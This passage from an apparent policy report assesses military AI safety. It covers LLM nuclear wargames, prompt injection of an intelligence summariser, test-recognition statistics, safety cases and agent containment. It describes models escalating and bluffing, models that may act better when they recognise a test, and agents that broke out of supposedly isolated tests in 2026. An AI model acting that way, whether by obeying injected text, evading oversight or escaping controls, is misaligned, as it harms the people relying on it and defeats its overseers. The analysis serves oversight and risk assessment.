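On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and then chose a public statement of intent and a private action. The statement didn't have to match the action, so a model could bluff. The models had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne scored each action for severity, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew it was an accident.

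In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys a country's cities and main forces.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack or went further | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
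| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident raised the lower level it had picked to the maximum. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats also worked badly, as the opponent reduced its own aggression only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

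GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was cautious in games without one, rarely using nuclear weapons and losing every match against the other two models, but when there was a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. On Payne's severity scale, where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full strategic war, the median score of its most severe action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

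### From a game to a headquarters

These percentages are not an estimate of what a model would do in a real war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The rules produced a winner in every game, and the models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them unpredictable. In at least one scenario, the attacking side was told that its opportunity might not come again. These conditions give a model several reasons to act aggressively in order to play its part well.

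There were also no human players, so we can't tell how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but small differences in how the researchers described the scenario had a large effect on the models' behavior.

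A model at a headquarters would also have a different role from Payne's models, which made the final decision for a whole country. It would write recommendations for people to compare with their own information. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The Pentagon also changes its models often, so a ranking of three models soon goes out of date.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful than the overall rate of nuclear use because it compares the same model under different conditions. It suggests that cautious answers in a relaxed exercise may not predict the answers in a crisis with a deadline. The evidence is still limited because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and something else in those scenarios could have caused part of the change. A better test would run the same crisis many times and change only the deadline.

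Given the unused concessions, researchers could test more directly whether models leave compromise out when they list options for a tired staff. That omission could push the staff towards war even if the model never recommended it. Payne's results don't show that models leave out compromise when they act as advisers.

### What can go wrong that couldn't before

Testing the Patriot was difficult, but its testers knew they had to check whether it classified aircraft and missiles correctly. Nobody can list everything that two million people will ask GenAI.mil. If each of them asked ten questions a week and one answer in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, there would be 20,000 such mistakes a week, spread across subjects that no tester had thought of. Most would probably be harmless or easy to spot, but readers have few clues that a fluent answer about an unfamiliar subject is wrong.

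The training data is another problem. Developers rarely publish a full list of the text they used, so an armed force can't easily check whether the data covered a particular region badly or whether an enemy had planted false information in it. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) thinks false information would be highly likely to cause a crisis if armed forces used AGI to analyse nuclear early-warning data and nobody could examine how it reached its conclusions. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could at least compare the computer's report with the sensors.

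An enemy can also manipulate a language model with words, because the model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. If an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise 500 captured messages, and one of them tells any AI system to leave out all mention of a certain bridge, the model may obey. This is called prompt injection. An enemy could use a decoy to fool a Patriot about what was in the sky, but could not give it a new task through its radar. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that commercial models create new ways to attack the military systems that use them, and that armed forces may need to keep military systems separate from commercial models.

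A general-purpose model with access to many records can also reveal too much. Garrett Lee, of the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical case to MeriTalk in which an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, and someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No single document contains the answer, but the model can work it out by combining them, and that answer is more sensitive than any of its sources.

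Many military functions may depend on the same model and so share its faults. Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and he wants several available. Having several helps when one supplier falls behind or leaves, but it does less to catch errors. A unit that uses only Grok won't notice a mistake that ChatGPT would have avoided unless somebody compares their answers. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes.

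The Pentagon has few people working on these risks. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten positions in February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), in *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs*. Officials told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

### Would an AGI win wars?

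Some military writers expect AI to change much more than paperwork. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, more significant than even nuclear weapons, and thinks that a country without it would have no defence against one that used it for evil. His article opens with a story set in 2030, in which an American AGI persuades the government to give it control of all defence systems. A Chinese AGI detects the threat within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The plot closely resembles that of *Colossus*, except that Colossus and its Soviet counterpart cooperate.

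The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the advantages to be real but limited. War is competitive, so each side avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can use one of two valleys and chooses by tossing a coin, while the defender can guard only one. If the defender guards the northern valley with probability $q$, the chance of guarding the right one is

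$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A brilliant defender does no better than a foolish one. Flying a drone over the valleys could help, and an AGI might be very good at finding such solutions. But the enemy can use camouflage or shoot down the drone. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have countered drones with jamming and even simple nets.

He also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, at least at first, because existing AI solves hard problems but fails at surprisingly basic ones. A motivated enemy would look for those failures and exploit them. As a small example, in two of Payne's games Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before being destroyed by GPT-5.2. Gemini had even raised the possibility that the restraint might be hiding an attack, but it still predicted the wrong move. A system could therefore beat human officers on average but lose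 badly to an opponent who had studied it.

Physical limits would also remain. Drones and ammunition have to be manufactured, and better planning can't replace them instantly. Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a country's most important interests, because hiding them is easier than finding them and even one surviving missile could cause intolerable damage. He adds that an AGI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to a network. That is generally true, but the Stuxnet malware reached isolated Iranian computers, probably on a USB drive someone carried in.

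Part of the disagreement comes from how writers define AGI. Zweibelson uses the term for a mind that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant field, which most writers call superintelligence, while Weisiger imagines a system that outperforms people on average but still has odd weaknesses. Weisiger's account fits existing AI much better. His argument about blind spots would be weaker against the machine Zweibelson describes, although that machine would still need factories and ammunition. Dumbacher similarly argues that AGI would be an information technology and would have military effects only once people connected it to hardware or infrastructure.

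If the first country to build AGI could defeat all the others, its rivals would have a reason to race it, or even to attack before it finished. Weisiger thinks the first country's advantage would be too small to justify either, and that military AI will destabilise international politics only if leaders believe the more dramatic claims about it.

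## How should the safety of each kind be assessed?

Before a navy installs an automatic gun on a ship, its engineers write down what the gun is for. Nearly every later step of the safety assessment depends on that description, including the choice of accidents to consider and tests to run. Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose agent, so assessors use other methods, which are newer and give weaker guarantees.

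### Approving a narrow weapon

A ship-defence gun is intended to destroy missiles that are about to hit the ship. Its operating envelope is the range of conditions engineers designed and tested it for, such as target speed, weather and the number of friendly aircraft nearby. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, distinguishes reliability from robustness. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one keeps performing under varied conditions, including some outside the intended ones. A gun that never fails on a test range is reliable there but may not be robust.

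The engineers then list the hazards. The gun might fire at a friendly helicopter, fire while sailors are repairing it, or miss a real missile. Equipment on other ships can create hazards too. In 1991 the gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy foil released by the battleship *Missouri*, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers rate the severity and probability of each hazard. A catastrophic accident can kill somebody. A critical one can cause a permanent partial disability, a marginal one can cost somebody a day's work, and a negligible one does less than that. The standard combines the two ratings into a level of risk, and its appendix suggests figures for the probabilities:

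| Probability during the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

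Under the standard, a deadly hazard is never rated "low", however rare the accident becomes, so the engineers would have to eliminate it. If they can't, the standard ranks design changes above warnings and training. For example, a metal stop keeps the gun from pointing at the ship's own flight deck even when the software is wrong, while training depends on the sailors remembering it.

Probability ratings suit parts that wear out, because engineers have records of how often those parts break. According to the standard, historical data can't provide a failure probability for a single software function. Engineers therefore assess software by combining the severity of the hazard with the amount of control the software has. If the software could kill people before anyone can intervene, they have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They can do this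 for software built from written rules, but reading a neural network's code reveals little because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Such a weapon must pass realistic tests against enemies who adapt to it. If it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from an operator. Engineers must test it again after software changes, and lawyers must check that its intended use complies with the law of war.

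The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person must approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

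A similar problem affects the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

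Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The ship-defence gun doesn't, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against objects such as missiles. The exemption makes some sense, since the gun has a narrow job and the crew may have only seconds to respond. But it isn't evidence that a system is safe, because the Patriot also defended bases under supervision and killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

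In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Details of the 2023 text may already be out of date.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's auditors of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Monitoring matters because it is how an armed force finds out that a weapon has left its operating envelope. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage.

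Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo he signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to finish reviews once they have the information they need. It also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

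The memo asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking their troops. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. Firing logic that suited a nuclear war was dangerous in the crowded airspace where the Patriot operated, and a counter-drone gun that is safe in a desert could be dangerous beside an airport.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

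Suppose a gun goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure, and let $p$ be its true probability of failing in any one trial. The chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. We want the highest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an automated gun completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 4,700 trials. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

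Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights. A system that failed at that rate per trial would still have an 86 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To support a claim that the rate was lower, engineers would need 60,000 trials without a failure, more than the 41,000 friendly flights in the invasion. They can run that many in a simulator, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents radar, weather and other aircraft.

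The trials must be independent. If engineers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the gun does the same thing every time it meets the same scenario, they have 30 useful trials instead of 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

They must also resemble real use. Let $w$ be the share of real use that falls outside the tested conditions. The overall failure rate is

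$$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{inside}} + w\,p_{\text{outside}}$$

If the gun fails once in 1,000 times inside its envelope and half the time outside it, and only 1 per cent of its use falls outside, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 6 in 1,000, which is six times the rate measured in the tests.

With machine learning, a weapon's test results can also improve while its performance elsewhere gets worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time it makes a mistake, engineers adjust it to do better in Europe. The adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though its original training included tropical terrain, and nobody notices because nobody tests it there.

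An enemy also chooses the conditions of an attack. A disguise that fools the gun might never appear in a random sample of trials, but an enemy who discovers it could use it in every attack, so the rule of three can't set a limit on that risk. Assessors also need people who try to defeat the system, and how much a clean result shows depends on those people's skill.

### Testing a general-purpose agent

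The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as outside them. Narrow systems usually meet this condition, because a gun's software has no information about whether anyone is testing it. But people can build test recognition into a narrow system. Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution during them. Regulators exposed this in 2015. Someone had to write that function, and an inspector with access to the code could in principle have found it.

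A general-purpose model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to. In one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the measured rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 review reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test and that it recognises a share $r$ of them. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound becomes

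$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With 3,000 clean trials and a recognition rate $r$ of 20.6 per cent, the bound rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. At 99 per cent it rises to 1 in 10, and at 100 per cent the tests provide no evidence. These bounds hold only if recognition is random. It probably isn't, because the most extreme scenarios, which test the most dangerous behaviour, are also likely to look the most artificial.

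A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures may be too low where they rely on the model's written reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what the model does. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it treated a real company as part of the exercise.

The requirement that trials resemble real use is even harder to meet. An assessor can draw 3,000 tasks from an office's past work, but the next user may ask for something that isn't among them. A small error rate also matters more in long tasks. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the task, a 100-step task fails about 9.5 per cent of the time.

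The system may also change after the tests. The White House memorandum requires agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help keep the tested version in use, but the agency could still change the system by adding a tool or rewriting the instructions.

### What can an approver sign off?

Under conventional risk approval, an official needs a list of a system's activities in advance, because they can't weigh the risks of activities nobody has described. The Pentagon's AI principles require "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses. An agent that can take on any office task doesn't meet that requirement unless somebody restricts it to defined uses.

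Companies have responded by restricting their agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for an Australian government department, draws on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. Companies gave broader tasks to agents that worked inside the firm, where staff or a program could check the results. Agents that dealt with the public had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from an approved handbook. Reid and colleagues found no clear use yet for a flexible, highly autonomous agent that deals with outsiders. Their sample is small, and they describe it as a snapshot of a fast-changing market.

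Another option is to approve each result instead of the whole system, as the Pentagon does with software. Under a rule in force since September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Checking an attack plan depends much more on human judgement, because a commander can't test it before ordering the attack the way a developer can test code by running it.

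### Methods for general-purpose models

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do. For example, a tester might give it a computer with a known security flaw and see whether it can break in. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. The tests themselves can be dangerous, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

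Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers might give it an impossible task and see whether it cheats, or give it a reason to deceive its supervisor. Uuk and colleagues recommend testing for deceptive behaviour directly rather than asking models about themselves. A model may answer a question about itself correctly because it has memorised similar text, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can use the knowledge. They also warn that influential studies probably overrepresent striking behaviour, since researchers pay less attention to experiments in which the model does nothing unusual.

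Developers use capability results to set thresholds. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A threshold commits a company to a response before it has a valuable product to sell. But the company usually writes the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can revise it later. Thresholds also cover only a few very serious dangers, so a model far below every threshold could still write a disastrous evacuation plan.

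A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument for advanced AI:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It is trustworthy, so it would behave well even though it could do serious harm.
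- Other, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability is enough for most narrow systems, because their equipment limits the damage they can do. It may also be enough for a weak general model. As general models become more capable, developers have to rely more on controls or on the model's trustworthiness, and the evidence for trustworthiness comes largely from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

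A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer who looks for flaws in the argument offers some protection if they have enough time and access.

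Monitoring continues after a system enters use, so it can catch problems that testing didn't cover. Monitoring of agents has to work quickly because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than people can intervene. They also distinguish controls that prevent a failure from those that limit the damage once it has begun. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring necessary but insufficient for the most dangerous systems, because it might miss the worst incidents.

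### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act treats systems with an intended purpose differently from general-purpose models. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk because of its use. Its provider will have to manage the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider will also have to design the program so that people can supervise it and stay aware of automation bias.

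General-purpose models have no single use to judge, so the Act regulates the model itself. All providers must supply technical documentation, with some exceptions for openly released models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks to assess.

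The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure and gives companies a clear rule, but it is a rough guide to danger. It doesn't account for the tools a customer will connect to the model. A smaller specialised model, such as one that designs toxins, could be more dangerous in one area and still fall below the threshold.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a general-purpose model to both armies and civilians, it still has to meet the Act's rules for that model. But the Act doesn't require anyone to assess a version that an army has connected to secret data and weapons.

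American military policy has different gaps. Directive 3000.09 covers the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it excludes cyber capabilities, mines and systems that aren't weapons. Just Security says it isn't clear where planning agents fit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging systems by their behaviour instead. Under their test, a system would need extra oversight if it both depends on machine learning that brings risks such as failure in unfamiliar conditions and helps make or inform decisions about the use of lethal force. A planning assistant could qualify even if a person makes every final decision.

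In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

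The companies would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt. This would be useful because the Pentagon can't learn how a model behaved during training by testing the finished product. But the bill relies on companies to notice problems and decide which ones are material, and its security guidance would be voluntary. The reported provisions set no standard that a model must meet before a commander can use it.

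### One procedure, three cases

An assessor can still ask the same questions about very different systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that rules may apply identical standards to very different agents if they don't account for degrees of autonomy. The procedure below avoids this by basing the strictness of the assessment on the answers. The three systems are a missile-defence computer, a planning assistant built on a language model, and a frontier agent that protects a military network.

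| Step | Missile-defence computer | Planning assistant | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the job | Shoot down missiles aimed at one base | Draft supply and evacuation plans for officers | Find and repair weaknesses in a network |
| 2. List what it can affect | Its launchers | Text on a screen and the officers who read it | Every system it can log in to, now or later |
| 3. Work out the worst case | Every loaded interceptor hits a friendly aircraft | Officers adopt a plan based on a serious error | The network fails, or the agent attacks outsiders |
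| 4. Collect evidence | Thousands of varied trials, simulated and live | Trials on past plans, with false documents mixed in | Tests of capabilities and tendencies |
| 5. Test the human check | Crews face false targets under time pressure | Officers look for planted errors | Staff try to detect and stop a misbehaving agent |
| 6. Decide what reopens the case | New software, airspace or enemy tactics | A new model, database or type of plan | A new model, tool, permission or task |

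The number of loaded interceptors sets a known limit on the harm the missile-defence computer can do. The assessor can combine the trials' upper bound on the chance of shooting down a friendly flight with the number of such flights expected near the base. If 10,000 flights are due and the bound is 1 in 1,000 per flight, the assessor can't rule out ten shootdowns, so automatic mode is unacceptable in normal conditions. It may be justified during a heavy missile attack, after commanders have cleared friendly aircraft from the area. The approval should name these conditions, and crews should practise switching modes, since one of the Patriot's victims died after an officer misunderstood what "ready" would do.

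The assessor has to test the planning assistant and the officers who use it together. The assessor could plant one serious error in each of 60 plans and give each plan to a different officer. If the officers found all 60 errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of missed errors would be about 3/60, or 5 per cent. The experiment should be repeated with tired officers and a short deadline, because a result from a quiet classroom may not hold in a crisis. A second group should write plans without the assistant for comparison, since the old method also produces mistakes.

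If the results are good, the assessor can approve the assistant for supply and evacuation plans. Using the same software to choose bombing targets would still require a new assessment. The assistant should link each important claim to its source so that officers can check it, and it should have no way to send orders. Technical limits on what it can access are safer than an instruction to avoid certain subjects, because prompt injection might override the instruction.

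The frontier agent is the hardest case because the assessor can't complete step 2. A forgotten password could give the agent access to a system that nobody listed. The assessor can't realistically run enough tests, even if the agent passes them all, to show that its failure rate is low for every task it might invent on such a network, particularly if it recognises some of the tests. The assessor therefore has to reduce the worst case first by limiting what the agent can reach.

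The agent could start on a copy of the network that has no connection to the internet or to weapons. Its accounts should expire automatically, it should be unable to alter its own activity records, and someone outside the system should be able to cut it off. The assessor should have a separate team attack these barriers before the agent arrives, because the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 did so from tests that people wrongly believed were isolated. After each stage without serious problems, the agent could get access to one more part of the real network.

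These limits make the agent less useful. It can find weaknesses and write repairs on a copy of the network, but people have to review and install the repairs, which could take days. An enemy already inside the network may act sooner, so a commander might reasonably decide to give the agent more access. That would mean accepting a risk nobody has measured, so the decision should go to an official senior enough to accept a "high" risk under MIL-STD-882E. The extra access should end when the emergency does.
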